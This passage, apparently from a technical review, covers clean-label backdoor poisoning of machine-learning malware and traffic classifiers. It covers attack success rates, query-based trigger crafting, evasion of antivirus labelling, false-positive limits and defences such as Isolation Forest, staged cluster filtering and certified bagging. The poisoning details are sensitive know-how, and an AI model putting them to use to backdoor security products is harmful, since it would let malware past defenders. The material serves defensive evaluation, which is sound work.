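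Xin and colleagues collected 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, and used 32,000 for the update. They tested MalConv, which D'Onghia and colleagues also attacked, and MalConvGCG, a version designed for longer files. The comparison attack put the same kind of trigger, but not the extra bytes, into benign programs. The table shows the average ASR over five runs, with a range where the two ways of fitting the extra bytes into a file gave different results.

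| Model | Poisoned programs | Share of the update | Trigger only | Trigger and extra bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 320 | 1% | 5.5% | 65.4–73.0% |
| MalConv | 640 | 2% | 7.6% | 62.9–66.5% |
| MalConv | 1,600 | 5% | 20.1% | 70.5–76.7% |
| MalConv | 3,200 | 10% | 30.5% | 72.8–76.9% |
| MalConvGCG | 320 | 1% | 9.6% | 13.7–13.9% |
| MalConvGCG | 3,200 | 10% | 26.7% | 37.6–45.6% |

Against MalConv, poisoning with 320 altered programs was more than twice as successful as poisoning with 3,200 programs that had only the trigger added. Supplying more altered programs barely helped, partly because the attacker used the highest-scoring ones first. The paper claims an attack success rate above 90% for MalConv at the 1% poisoning rate. Individual runs reached that level, but the averages were 65% and 73%, with standard deviations of about 20 percentage points.

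The gain against MalConvGCG was small at a 1% poisoning rate, where the choice of trigger mattered more. Xin and colleagues combined their method with an existing trigger that pushes files towards "benign" even without poisoning, which raised that trigger's ASR from 64.6% to over 99%. With another trigger, whose bytes differ from file to file, one way of adding the extra bytes raised the ASR from 1.7% to 82.0%, while the other raised it only to 1.8%.

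These rates count all triggered malware in the test set, including any that a clean model would miss. Including those samples probably makes little difference, because the clean models were almost 99% accurate and the trigger alone succeeded only 5.5% of the time against MalConv.

The method reduces the number of files needed but requires many queries. The search tests 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or about 1,000 queries per program. Preparing 320 programs therefore takes at least 320,000 queries, and more if the attacker prepares extra programs and keeps only the best. A company could notice that many queries or hide the exact scores, whereas an attacker who selects existing files with a surrogate model does not need to contact the company.

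The altered programs must also keep their benign labels. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 programs of each version to VirusTotal. When the search started from random bytes, the target model gave the programs an average score of about 0.85, but only 1% were flagged by at least five antivirus products. When it started from pieces of real malware, 97% were flagged by that many. Those programs also failed to produce a working backdoor, probably because they shared malicious patterns that interfered with the trigger.

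EMBER2024 labels a program benign only if it has no detections, so having fewer than five is not enough. The altered programs averaged about half a detection each, so some would have received no label and dropped out of the training data. Only those with no detections would count towards the attacker's budget under that rule, and the paper does not report how many there were.

### What to state along with the rate

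Attacks that poison 1% of the training data can therefore differ greatly in strength. A useful description includes the number of poisoned files, their share of the training data and of their class, whether the attacker picks files at random, selects unusual ones or creates them, and how many would survive labelling and any screening before training. In Xin and colleagues' attack, the poisoned files are 320 benign programs, which make up 1% of a 32,000-program update and about 2% of its benign half, and each is altered using about 1,000 queries to the current model. A claim that a defence withstands 1% poisoning needs the same details, because a test with randomly chosen files may not have exposed the defence to a strong attack.

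## The defender's goal and the limit on false positives

A workable defence has to lower the attack success rate without flagging too many harmless files or missing more ordinary malware. Flagging every file as malicious would stop every backdoor, but it would also make the product unusable.

Let s(x) be the score that the model gives to file x, and let t be the operating threshold, so the product flags x when s(x) > t. The defender chooses a threshold and a way of training or repairing the model in order to:

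minimise ASR, subject to FPR ≤ a and detection rate ≥ d

Here a is the highest FPR the company can accept, and d is the lowest acceptable detection rate for malware without a trigger. All three rates must be for the same model at the same threshold. Flagging everything would be the best solution if a did not limit false positives. The minimum d excludes a rule that flags only files containing the trigger, which would otherwise look perfect despite missing all other malware.

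Studies rarely give values for a and d. In the mitigation study, Severi and colleagues say that security models must meet hard limits on false positives before companies can deploy them, which rules out defences with mathematical guarantees because those defences lose too much accuracy. They want a defence to have a minimal effect on the FPR but give no figure.

### Four ways to defend a classifier

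Defences try to lower the ASR at different points in the life of a model:

- Prevention stops poisoned files from influencing the model, for example by removing suspicious files before training.
- Detection establishes whether a model or its training data contains a backdoor.
- Removal changes a trained model so that it no longer responds to the trigger.
- Blocking uses a filter that examines each incoming file and stops those that seem to carry a trigger.

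Detecting a backdoor does not lower the attack success rate (ASR) until someone retrains, repairs or withdraws the model. If a defence wrongly flags a clean model, the company investigates or retrains it unnecessarily, whereas a defence that wrongly blocks an input stops a customer's harmless file.

A blocking filter's false positives therefore count towards the same limit as the classifier's. *TED-LaST* (2025), a filter tested on image classifiers, allows an FPR of 5% and describes this as acceptable in practice. If a malware classifier flags 0.1% of harmless files and such a filter flags 5%, the product wrongly blocks between 5% and 5.1% of them. With a million harmless files a day, that is at least 50,000 files.

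### Why a small false positive rate produces many false alarms

Benign files usually far outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false-positive rate (FPR) can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000,000 benign and 1,000 malicious files a day and detects 95% of the malware. It raises 950 real alarms whatever its FPR, and an FPR of 0.1% adds 1,000 false ones.

| FPR | False alarms per day | All alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
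|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 20,950 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,950 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,050 | 90.5% |

With M malicious files, B benign files and a detection rate of r, the last column is:

share of real alarms = (M × r) / (M × r + B × FPR)

When B is so much larger than M, detecting more malware barely raises the share of alarms that are real. At an FPR of 2%, detecting all the malware would raise that share only from 4.5% to 4.8%.

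Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer installation. He assumed it produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector flagged every intrusion record, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at 1 in 1,000. The inputs were estimates, but the conclusion holds whenever attacks are this rare.

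Axelsson also argued that if few alarms were real, the person responsible would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to check each one. Similarly, staff at an operations centre described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) treated about 9,000 of roughly 290,000 intrusion-detection rules as informational because some rules raised so many false alarms. They used these rules only to search for threats or to support an investigation that another alert had started. A defence that makes a classifier raise too many false alarms could also lead staff to ignore its correct ones.

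### Limits that organisations use

*MADE* (Oprea, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives actual limits from a large enterprise. MADE takes the internet domains that company computers contact and ranks them by how likely they are to belong to malware operators. The company's analysts would accept at most 50 alerts a week and an FPR of around 1 in 10,000. In a month of testing, 97 of the 100 highest-ranked domains were malicious. The other three were false positives from a test set of 50,000 domains, which gives an FPR of 0.006%.

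Malware detection can require similar or stricter limits. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) report in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* that it often needs an FPR of 0.01% or lower. On a large dataset from the security company Sophos, their best type of model detected 80% of malware at an FPR of 0.001%, compared with an expected 69% for earlier methods. A company using this model at that limit would miss a fifth of the malware even if no attacker had poisoned the model.

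Recent counts of alerts vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted 24,000 to 134,000 a day at a US supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. The counts probably differ partly because some include alerts that software handles before they reach an analyst. In the worked example, an FPR of 0.1% would produce almost twice as many alarms as *From Hype to ROI* cites for the largest organisations. A security company would divide its alarms among many customers, so it could tolerate more in total.

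Only about 0.01% of the alerts at the supercomputing centre were linked to successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, which are alerts that correctly report an event for which the organisation has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java kept for an old system. Practitioners whom Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed for *99% False Positives* also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. These alerts take up analysts' time even though they are correct, so a classifier's FPR on a labelled test set may understate the work it creates.

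The centre's network alerts also could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks that occurred while Yang and colleagues were collecting data. A defence that reduces false alarms by detecting less malware may therefore leave the organisation worse off.

Operational reports sometimes use "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that are false. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, cite a centre that lowered this figure from 78% to 48%. The figure almost certainly describes alerts, because the centre's tools are very unlikely to have flagged 78% of all harmless activity. In the worked example, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to 51% of alerts being false, so someone who confused the two measures could be wrong by a factor of about 500.

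A limit on false positives of 0.01% to 0.1% is reasonable for testing a defence, or 0.001% for products that handle very large numbers of files. There is no single correct limit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue by limits that each site sets for itself, including one on the share of alerts that nobody investigates.

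Low limits also require large test sets. EMBER's test set contains 100,000 benign programs, so an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to 10 false positives and 0.001% to 1. Chance alone could easily change 10 false positives to 7 or 13.

### How the threshold changes the attack success rate

To meet a lower limit on the false positive rate, a company raises the operating threshold, so that only files with very high scores set off an alarm. This makes a backdoor attack easier, because the backdoor only has to lower malware's score to just below the threshold, even if the file still looks suspicious.

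Suppose ten malicious files carry a trigger. A clean model would give each of them a score above 0.95, but the backdoored model gives them these scores:

0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.62, 0.55, 0.41, 0.30, 0.12

Suppose also that the company can choose between three thresholds.

| FPR limit | Threshold | Triggered files that pass | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.80 | 6 of 10 | 60% |
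| 0.01% | 0.95 | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The model, trigger and files are the same in every row. A researcher who used the first threshold would report that the attack is weak, even though it would be very effective against a company using the last.

The ASR does not always rise with the threshold, because the clean model can also detect fewer files. If the clean model had scored only the first two files above 0.95, the ASR in the last row would be one in two, or 50%, even though nine of the ten files would still pass. Reporting both the ASR and the share of all triggered malware that passes keeps readers from assuming that a lower ASR means less malware passes.

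The FPR limit also mattered in Lan and colleagues' label-spoofing experiments, which used no trigger. Their neural network's detection rate fell more at the stricter limit.

Many backdoor results come from models with higher FPRs than the operational limits allow. The clean models in the malware study by Severi and colleagues had an FPR of 0.25% for PDF documents, 0.26% for Android apps, and 0.67% and 1.12% for the two Windows classifiers. On a million benign files a day, those rates would produce 2,500 to 11,200 false alarms. Raising a backdoored model's threshold to reach an FPR of 0.01% would let through at least as many triggered files as before, and possibly many more.

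The threshold matters just as much when testing a defence. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 60% to 20% but raises the FPR from 0.1% to 0.5%. A company with a limit of 0.1% would have to raise the threshold, which would let through some of the triggered malware that the defence had caught. A fair comparison sets the threshold separately for the defended and undefended models so that both have the same FPR. The mitigation study does not do this for malware. It reports the ASR after cleaning at an FPR of about 2%, so its results do not show how well the defence would work at 0.1%.

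Researchers can show the whole trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, which produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a backdoored model, they need two curves, one for ordinary malware and one for triggered malware. If the backdoor is well hidden, the first curve will look almost the same as a clean model's, and the second will be much lower. An average over the whole curve can hide a failure at the low FPRs that companies use, so researchers should also report both detection rates at the chosen FPR limit.

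### Attackers must also keep false positives stable

A sudden rise in false positives would lead a company to investigate its new model and perhaps return to the old one. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues therefore measured both the accuracy and the false-positive rate (FPR) of each backdoored model. Poisoning changed the FPR by less than 0.1 percentage points for the Windows decision trees and by less than 0.08 points on average for Android apps. For the Windows neural network, the average increase was about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

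Whether a company would notice the increase depends on its existing false positive rate. On a million benign files a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points means 1,000 more false alarms. The decision trees would already produce about 11,200, so the rise would be less than 9%. A product with a limit of 0.01% would normally produce 100, and the same increase would take it to 1,100. The increase might well be smaller at a stricter threshold, but the study did not measure this.

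A company may also choose a new threshold after each retraining to keep the false-positive rate constant. Any damage to the model would then appear as a lower detection rate for ordinary malware. To stay hidden from such a company, the attacker must leave the scores of the most suspicious-looking benign files almost unchanged, because these files determine the threshold.

### Discarded training files are not false alarms

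Defences that clean the training data make another kind of mistake by removing harmless, unpoisoned files. Papers may call these removals false positives too, but customers never see them.

In one test in the malware study, the anomaly detector Isolation Forest removed all 6,000 poisoned programs from the EMBER training set, along with 11,184 clean ones, about 3.7% of the benign training programs. Severi and colleagues describe this as a relatively low number of false positives. A company with plenty of training data might accept that loss, although a classifier that wrongly flagged the same share of benign files would raise 37,000 false alarms a day in the worked example.

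The FPR of the retrained model depends on which files are discarded, not just how many. Removing a few hundred unusual programs may leave the model with no examples of a type of harmless software, which it could then start to flag, while removing 10,000 near-identical copies of a common program may have no effect. In the mitigation study, Severi and colleagues warn that removing groups of files may particularly harm performance on uncommon samples. An evaluation therefore has to report both the share of clean files discarded and the FPR of the final model on new files.

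### What the defender may have and know

The choice of defence also depends on the defender's resources, which vary between companies and between studies.

| Resource | What the defender can do with it | When the defender may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Search for poisoned files and remove them | The company bought the model, or trains it jointly without seeing other members' data |
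| A trusted clean set | Repair a model or compare new data with verified data | Verification costs too much, or the verified files are too few |
| Power to retrain | Train again after cleaning, or train several models and compare them | The company bought a finished detection engine |
| Knowledge of the architecture and parameters | Inspect or change the model's internal parts | The seller keeps the design secret |
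| Knowledge that poisoned files have benign labels | Search only the benign class and treat the malware class as clean | The attacker may want to cause false alarms instead |
| Knowledge that triggers use influential features | Search a few features instead of thousands | The attacker knows this and mixes in less influential features |

Retraining is usually practical for defenders who train their own models, because security models are small. Many of these models are sets of decision trees. Knowing the architecture helps less with trees, because they have no neurons to examine and methods for fine-tuning neural networks do not obviously transfer to them.

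The assumption about benign labels holds for clean-label attacks and also for an insider who labels triggered malware as benign, because in both cases the poisoned files end up in the benign class. It fails for label spoofing, but that attack has a different goal.

A company that buys a finished engine may have none of these resources. It can test the engine on its own files and filter the engine's inputs, but it has to rely on the seller for everything else.

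### The dispute over trusted clean data

Many defences developed for image classifiers assume that the defender has a trusted set of clean data. Giorgio Severi and Alina Oprea worked on two papers about security classifiers that disagree on whether this is realistic. The malware study says the assumption suits security companies because they often have internal, trusted sources of data, while the mitigation study says defenders should not take such data for granted because checking it requires expensive experts.

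An ordinary person can tell at a glance whether a photograph shows a stop sign, but an expert may have to examine a program's code and watch it run to decide whether it is harmless. Correctly judging each program still doesn't expose a clean-label attack, because the poisoned programs really are harmless. The expert also has to rule out a trigger shared by a group of programs, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

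Defenders of network traffic classifiers also need local knowledge. Yang and colleagues say that recognising benign triggers depends heavily on knowing the organisation and its alert system, so an outside worker could not do it reliably. MADE shows how little verified data even a large enterprise may have. After Oprea and colleagues had checked domains against several services, more than 90% still had no label. The researchers could not assume that these domains were benign, so they trained the system to distinguish malicious domains from unknown ones rather than from benign ones.

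A large antivirus company may have software it wrote itself, programs obtained directly from trusted developers, and files its staff examined during earlier investigations. These sources could plausibly provide thousands of clean files, but they are less likely to represent the full range of harmless software. According to the malware study, companies depend on outside feeds largely because they need to cover custom programs, many versions of popular software and the output of different compilers. A defence that uses a trusted set without this variety could treat unusual but harmless programs as suspicious.

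The size of the clean set also matters. In the mitigation study, one method of repairing a model was only partly effective with a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. For a training set the size of EMBER's, 5% is 30,000 programs. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 5,000 hours to check them, or about two and a half years of full-time work. For a company that trains on 100 million files, 5% would be five million.

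The two positions are compatible if the malware study refers to a small set and the mitigation study to a large, representative one. It is reasonable to assume that a large antivirus company has a few thousand trusted files, but less so for an organisation that monitors only its own network. Neither paper reports how much verified data any company has. A paper proposing a defence that needs a clean set should therefore report the set's size and source, and show how the results change when the set is smaller or comes from different software.

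## Defences that clean the training data

A company without a large trusted clean set can still search its training data for poisoned files and remove or alter them before training the final model. Researchers call this sanitisation. In a clean-label attack, the shared trigger is the only sign that the files are poisoned.

### Three searches for unusual files

Severi and colleagues tested three searches for poisoned samples on the EMBER malware dataset. The attacker had poisoned 6,000 benign programs, or 1% of the training set, with triggers built from the 17 features that an attacker can change without breaking a program. The defender had the poisoned data and knew that attackers choose influential features, so each search used only the 32 most important of EMBER's 2,351 features.

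- Spectral signatures: the defender finds the direction in feature space along which the benign programs vary most, scores each program by its position along that direction, and removes the 15% with the highest scores.
- HDBSCAN: this algorithm groups programs that lie close together, with a minimum of 3,000 programs per group. The defender compares each program's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and removes programs with a probability that depends on the result.
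- Isolation Forest: this algorithm repeatedly cuts the data at random values of random features. A program with unusual values ends up alone after only a few cuts, and the defender removes such programs.

The table shows results for two triggers, one with independently chosen rare values and one with a combination copied from real benign programs. The percentages of clean files are out of EMBER's roughly 300,000 benign training programs. "Detected" is the percentage of triggered malware that the model flags, before and after the defence.

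| Model and trigger | Search | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | Detected before | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,825 (64%) | 102,251 (34%) | 59.4 | 74.2 |
| | Spectral signatures | 962 (16%) | 45,000 (15%) | 59.4 | 71.2 |
| | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 11,184 (4%) | 59.4 | 99.2 |
| Decision trees, combined | HDBSCAN | 1,607 (27%) | 115,282 (38%) | 83.2 | 84.3 |
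| | Spectral signatures | 328 (5%) | 45,000 (15%) | 83.2 | 79.3 |
| | Isolation Forest | 204 (3%) | 8,927 (3%) | 83.2 | 83.7 |
| Neural network, rare values | HDBSCAN | 3,075 (51%) | 137,597 (46%) | 41.0 | 35.1 |
| | Spectral signatures | 906 (15%) | 45,000 (15%) | 41.0 | 64.1 |
| | Isolation Forest | 6,000 (100%) | 14,512 (5%) | 41.0 | 99.99 |
| Neural network, combined | HDBSCAN | 1,610 (27%) | 120,401 (40%) | 84.6 | 89.5 |
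| | Spectral signatures | 904 (15%) | 45,000 (15%) | 84.6 | 96.9 |
| | Isolation Forest | 175 (3%) | 13,289 (4%) | 84.6 | 80.3 |

Discarding files at random would remove the same share of poisoned and clean files. Spectral signatures did no better than that in three of the four cases and worse in the fourth. HDBSCAN did clearly better than random removal in only one case, where it also discarded a third of the clean benign programs. Isolation Forest removed all the poisoned files when the trigger used rare values or independently chosen common values. It did no better than random removal against the combined trigger, whose values many ordinary programs share.

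Isolation Forest's performance also depended on the choice of features. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned Windows programs, none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDF documents. With all the features included, most of the random cuts fall on features that the attacker has not changed.

The combined trigger escaped removal, but it was also a weak backdoor in this test, because both models detected over 83% of the malware carrying it even without a defence. Attackers who can change more features would not face that trade-off. In the earlier experiments, almost no malware carrying a combined trigger of 16 freely chosen features was detected.

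Some of the gains in the last column probably have little to do with removing poison. For the neural network with the combined trigger, spectral signatures removed only 904 of the 6,000 poisoned files, yet detection rose from 84.6% to 96.9%. The removal of 45,000 clean benign programs may have made the network more likely to classify files as malicious, or the difference may be due to chance. The FPR of the retrained models would help distinguish between these explanations, but the published comparison omits it.

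The test may also be unfair to spectral signatures, a defence developed for the internal layers of image-recognition networks. Decision trees have no such layers, so Severi and colleagues applied the defence to the feature vectors. In the mitigation study, they say that defences of this type are ineffective outside the model's own representation of the data.

Work by Steinhardt and colleagues on removing outliers shows one reason why trusted data are valuable. A defender who knows the true average of each class can filter out poisoned samples very effectively, but one who has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data does poorly, because the poison shifts the averages used to judge each sample.

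### Building up a clean set in stages

The defence that Severi and colleagues propose in the mitigation study uses no trusted data. It starts from a group of benign samples that is probably clean and adds others in stages, leaving the most suspicious until last. Each step relies on an assumption about the attack.

1. Keep the most important features. The defender fits a decision tree to part of the data and ranks features by entropy, as the attacker did in the network study. The researchers kept four of about 1,100 traffic features and 16 of about 2,300 program features. This assumes that the attacker uses influential features. With fewer features, the shared trigger values also have more effect on the distance between samples.
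2. Cluster the samples labelled benign. The clustering algorithm, OPTICS, finds dense groups and determines their number itself. The step assumes that all the poison has benign labels and that poisoned samples lie close together because they share the trigger.
3. Treat the largest cluster as clean, along with all the samples labelled malicious. The attacker wants to poison as few samples as possible, so the poisoned clusters should be small.
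4. Train a model on this clean set and measure its average error on each remaining cluster. Add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error, retrain, and repeat. This assumes that a model that has not learned the trigger will make large errors on poisoned samples, and that the defender can afford to train many models.
5. Stop once the clean set includes 80% of the clusters. Discard the rest, or patch them, and train the final model.

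The error in step 4 is the log loss. For a sample labelled benign, it is

loss = −ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the sample is malicious. A sample with p = 0.02 has a loss of 0.02, while one with p = 0.9 has a loss of 2.3.

Severi and colleagues tested the idea on one poisoned version of the CTU-13 traffic data, which OPTICS had divided into about 700 clusters. A model trained on the largest cluster and the malicious samples had a high loss on the cluster containing the poison. They then added each of the 20 clusters with the highest losses to the training set in turn. The loss on the poisoned cluster barely changed until they added that cluster. Checking every cluster this way would require training one model per cluster, and some experiments had over 1,000 clusters. Adding 5% of the clusters at a time takes about 16 rounds.

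The assumption about large errors is the weakest. A poisoned program is an ordinary benign program apart from its trigger, so a clean model may give it a low loss if the trigger uses values that the model already associates with benign programs. Its cluster would then join the clean set early. The researchers found that more of the poison entered the clean set when the attacker used the combined trigger. Attackers can make a backdoor stronger by poisoning benign files that resemble malware. This would probably make the poisoned files easier to isolate, because a clean model has a high loss on such files, but the researchers did not test this.

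The defender can also choose the suspicious clusters by how the loss changes. When the model trains on a poisoned cluster, it learns the trigger, so the loss on that cluster should fall sharply. The defender records the change Δ for each cluster added up to the 80% mark and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those changes. For any cluster, the score is

z = (Δ − μ) / σ

and the defender flags clusters whose loss falls unusually far. The researchers used a cut-off of two standard deviations.

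Discarding suspicious clusters, which Severi and colleagues call filtering, also removes any clean samples in them. Patching keeps the samples but replaces their values for the most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set. The defender can patch more features than were used for clustering, in case the trigger includes others. Patching changes only the feature vectors, so the defender doesn't have to build a program or connection that matches them.

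### Results on botnet traffic

The first results are for decision trees trained on the CTU-13 botnet data, with the full trigger from the network study and a cut-off at 80% of the clusters. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over five runs for each of two ways the attacker ranked the features.

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, filtering | FPR, filtering | F1, filtering | ASR, patching | FPR, patching | F1, patching |
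|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 85.93 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 90.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 0.04 | 94.84 | 10.95 | 0.05 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 95.43 | 9.75 | 0.03 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 87.13 | 9.30 | 0.05 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 96.50 | 10.95 | 0.00 | 95.27 |

Filtering nearly eliminated the attack, and patching reduced the ASR to 11% or less. Severi and colleagues say that patching generally preserves performance better. Its average F1 score is about one point higher, but filtering had the better score at three of the five poisoning rates. Patching's higher average comes from the 0.1% and 2% rates, where filtering lowered the F1 score most. Since this loss doesn't increase with the poisoning rate, it probably depends on which clean clusters filtering happens to leave out.

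Choosing clusters by the change in loss kept the F1 score between 95.4% and 97.1% and the FPR at 0.01% or less, but the attack succeeded much more often. The next table gives the ASR for the full trigger and for the generated trigger, which imitates benign traffic.

| Poisoning rate | Full, no defence | Full, filtering | Full, patching | Generated, no defence | Generated, filtering | Generated, patching |
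|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 30.3 |
| 0.5 | 85.8 | 30.2 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 44.1 |
| 1 | 88.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 43.2 | 33.9 | 62.1 | 43.0 | 60.7 |

This version of the defence achieved very little against the generated trigger, and in three cases the ASR rose. The 80% cut-off was also weak against this trigger, letting between 31% and 65% of the poisoned samples into the clean set. Severi and colleagues consider this less serious because the generated trigger is less effective in exchange for being stealthier. However, the generated trigger reached an ASR above 80% against decision trees in the network study, so a defender could face a stronger version than the one tested here.

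The defence also worked badly for a neural network. With the full trigger and the 80% cut-off, the network's F1 score was only 46–65%, compared with 86–97% for the decision trees, and its FPR was 0.8–1.6%. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned samples remained in the clean set. The defence can be applied without knowing what kind of model the company uses, but the choice of model affects how much damage the defence does.

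### Results on Windows programs

For malware, Severi and colleagues used decision trees and a random tenth of EMBER's labelled training data, or 60,000 programs. They ran each attack twice. The tables give the ASR with filtering and with patching. In the tables, "80%" means the fixed cut-off and "loss change" means the alternative rule. The figures for independent triggers are averages over two ways of choosing the values.

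| Poisoning rate | Independent, no defence | Filtering, 80% | Filtering, loss change | Combined, no defence | Filtering, loss change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 34.3 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 59.4 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 19.2 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 98.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 49.0 | 1.5 |

| Poisoning rate | Independent, no defence | Patching, 80% | Patching, loss change | Combined, no defence | Patching, loss change |
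|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5 | 25.7 | 19.5 | 3.9 | 19.9 |
| 1% | 34.3 | 25.1 | 36.1 | 9.1 | 36.0 |
| 2% | 59.4 | 68.2 | 47.2 | 19.2 | 36.4 |

Filtering by the change in loss worked best, reducing the ASR to 7% or less in every test, including those with the combined trigger, which Isolation Forest could not isolate. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the combined trigger's ASR fell from 49.0% to 1.5%. These results are the best evidence that a defender can remove a trigger made of common benign values without trusted data. However, they come from only two runs per rate, and the same rule had left about half of the full trigger's success intact on botnet traffic.

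Patching failed as a defence. More triggered malware passed with patching than without any defence in six of the nine comparisons, including all those with the combined trigger. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, patching raised the combined trigger's ASR from 3.9% to 19.9%. Severi and colleagues report that patching performs poorly on this task but do not explain the increase. Patching might give benign programs arbitrary mixtures of important values, so that the model learns to treat unusual mixtures, including those in triggered malware, as harmless. The patched vectors may also have kept parts of the trigger outside the patched features.

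After filtering, the models had an FPR of 2.0–2.4%. The tables for the mitigation study don't show how much the defence raised this rate, because they give no FPR for an undefended model trained on the same 60,000 programs. The malware study reports an FPR of 1.12% for clean decision trees on EMBER, but those trees learned from ten times as many programs, and a model trained on 60,000 would probably produce more false positives even without a defence.

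The patched models offer a fairer comparison because they come from the same 60,000 programs, and their FPR was 1.6–1.8%. Discarding the clusters instead of patching them added about 0.4 percentage points in most cases, or 4,000 more false alarms per million benign files. The difference is barely visible in the F1 scores, which stayed between 98.1% and 98.4% for both methods. Both methods' FPRs are far above the limits that companies use.

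### Poison with malicious labels

The staged defence would miss label spoofing because it never examines samples labelled malicious. Lan and colleagues tested a filter called Deep KNN against this attack. The filter compares each training sample's label with those of its k nearest neighbours.

The attack on TikTok used 100 altered versions of its feature vector, labelled malicious. At an FPR of 0.1%, decision trees with Drebin features wrongly flagged TikTok in 80% of runs without the filter, 30% with k = 3 and none with k = 11. With k = 11, however, the detection rate for ordinary malware fell from 86.8% to 69.3%. At an FPR of 1%, the decision trees flagged TikTok in every run, with or without the filter. At an FPR of 0.1%, the neural network flagged TikTok in 30% of runs without the filter and 80% with it.

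The filter did the most harm with another feature set, MalScan, which describes how an app's functions call each other. At an FPR of 0.1%, it reduced malware detection from 66.8% to 14.3% even though nobody had poisoned the data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the filter misses the spoofed samples because they lie close together, so each one's neighbours have the same false label. Comparing labels would probably not expose a clean-label backdoor either, because the poisoned files and their neighbours are all correctly labelled benign.

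### Nested training

Another way to clean data is to train several models on different parts of it and use them to evaluate the samples. In their malware study, Severi and colleagues describe an early version of this method, which Cretu and colleagues developed for network anomaly detectors. It trained many small models, each on a small portion of the data, and combined their outputs by voting.

Nested training also uses an ensemble of models trained on different subsets of the training data. Venkatesan and colleagues applied it to intrusion detection in 2021, and Ho and colleagues applied it to malware detection in 2022. Severi and colleagues knew of no other backdoor defence in cybersecurity when they wrote the mitigation study. They say nested training takes a lot of computation and makes the models less accurate.

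Methods that rely on voting work best if the poison reaches only a minority of the subsets. Suppose a company divides EMBER's 600,000 training programs at random into 100 subsets of 6,000 and trains a model on each. If an attacker has poisoned 30 programs, at least 70 of the models never see the trigger and can outvote the others. If the attacker has poisoned 6,000, each subset contains about 60 of them, and nearly every model could learn the backdoor, leaving no clean majority.

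### What a certified defence guarantees

All these defences could fail against an attack that their developers did not test. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, in *BagFlip* (2022), treat training and prediction as a single algorithm A, which takes a training set D and a file x and returns a label. The defence protects x against r poisoned samples if

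A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

for every training set D′ that the attacker could produce by changing up to r samples of D, and for every x′ that the attacker could produce by changing up to s features of x. The largest r for which the proof succeeds is the certified radius. Each file has its own radius, so studies report what share of a test set a defence certifies at a given r.

The condition covers any choice of trigger, values and benign files, even by an attacker who knows the defence. If a company suspects that its data already contain up to r poisoned samples, the certificate also shows that its model would have given the same answer without them. That answer may still be wrong, because a certified model is guaranteed to miss any malware that a clean model would have missed.

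Checking every possible training set is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10^30 for 1,000 samples and r = 10, where r is the number of changes the attacker can make. Their method, BagFlip, instead draws k training samples at random, randomly changes some features in them and in the file under test, and trains a model. It repeats this many times and takes the most common prediction. If that prediction leads by a large enough margin, the attacker cannot overturn it with r changes, and a statistical bound gives the value of r.

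The random draws help because many of them contain no poison. With n training samples, of which r are poisoned, the probability that a draw is clean is

(1 − r/n)^k

If an attacker has poisoned 30 of EMBER's 600,000 programs, a random draw of 3,000 has about an 86% chance of containing none of them. If the attacker has poisoned 6,000, the average draw contains 30 of them, and the chance of a clean draw is practically zero.

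The random changes to features make a trigger less likely to survive intact, but they also make the models less accurate. In the later paper *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) add that such methods typically have to retrain thousands of models to classify one file. A company can reuse the models for a fixed number of files before it has to train new ones.

### How partitioning produces a guarantee

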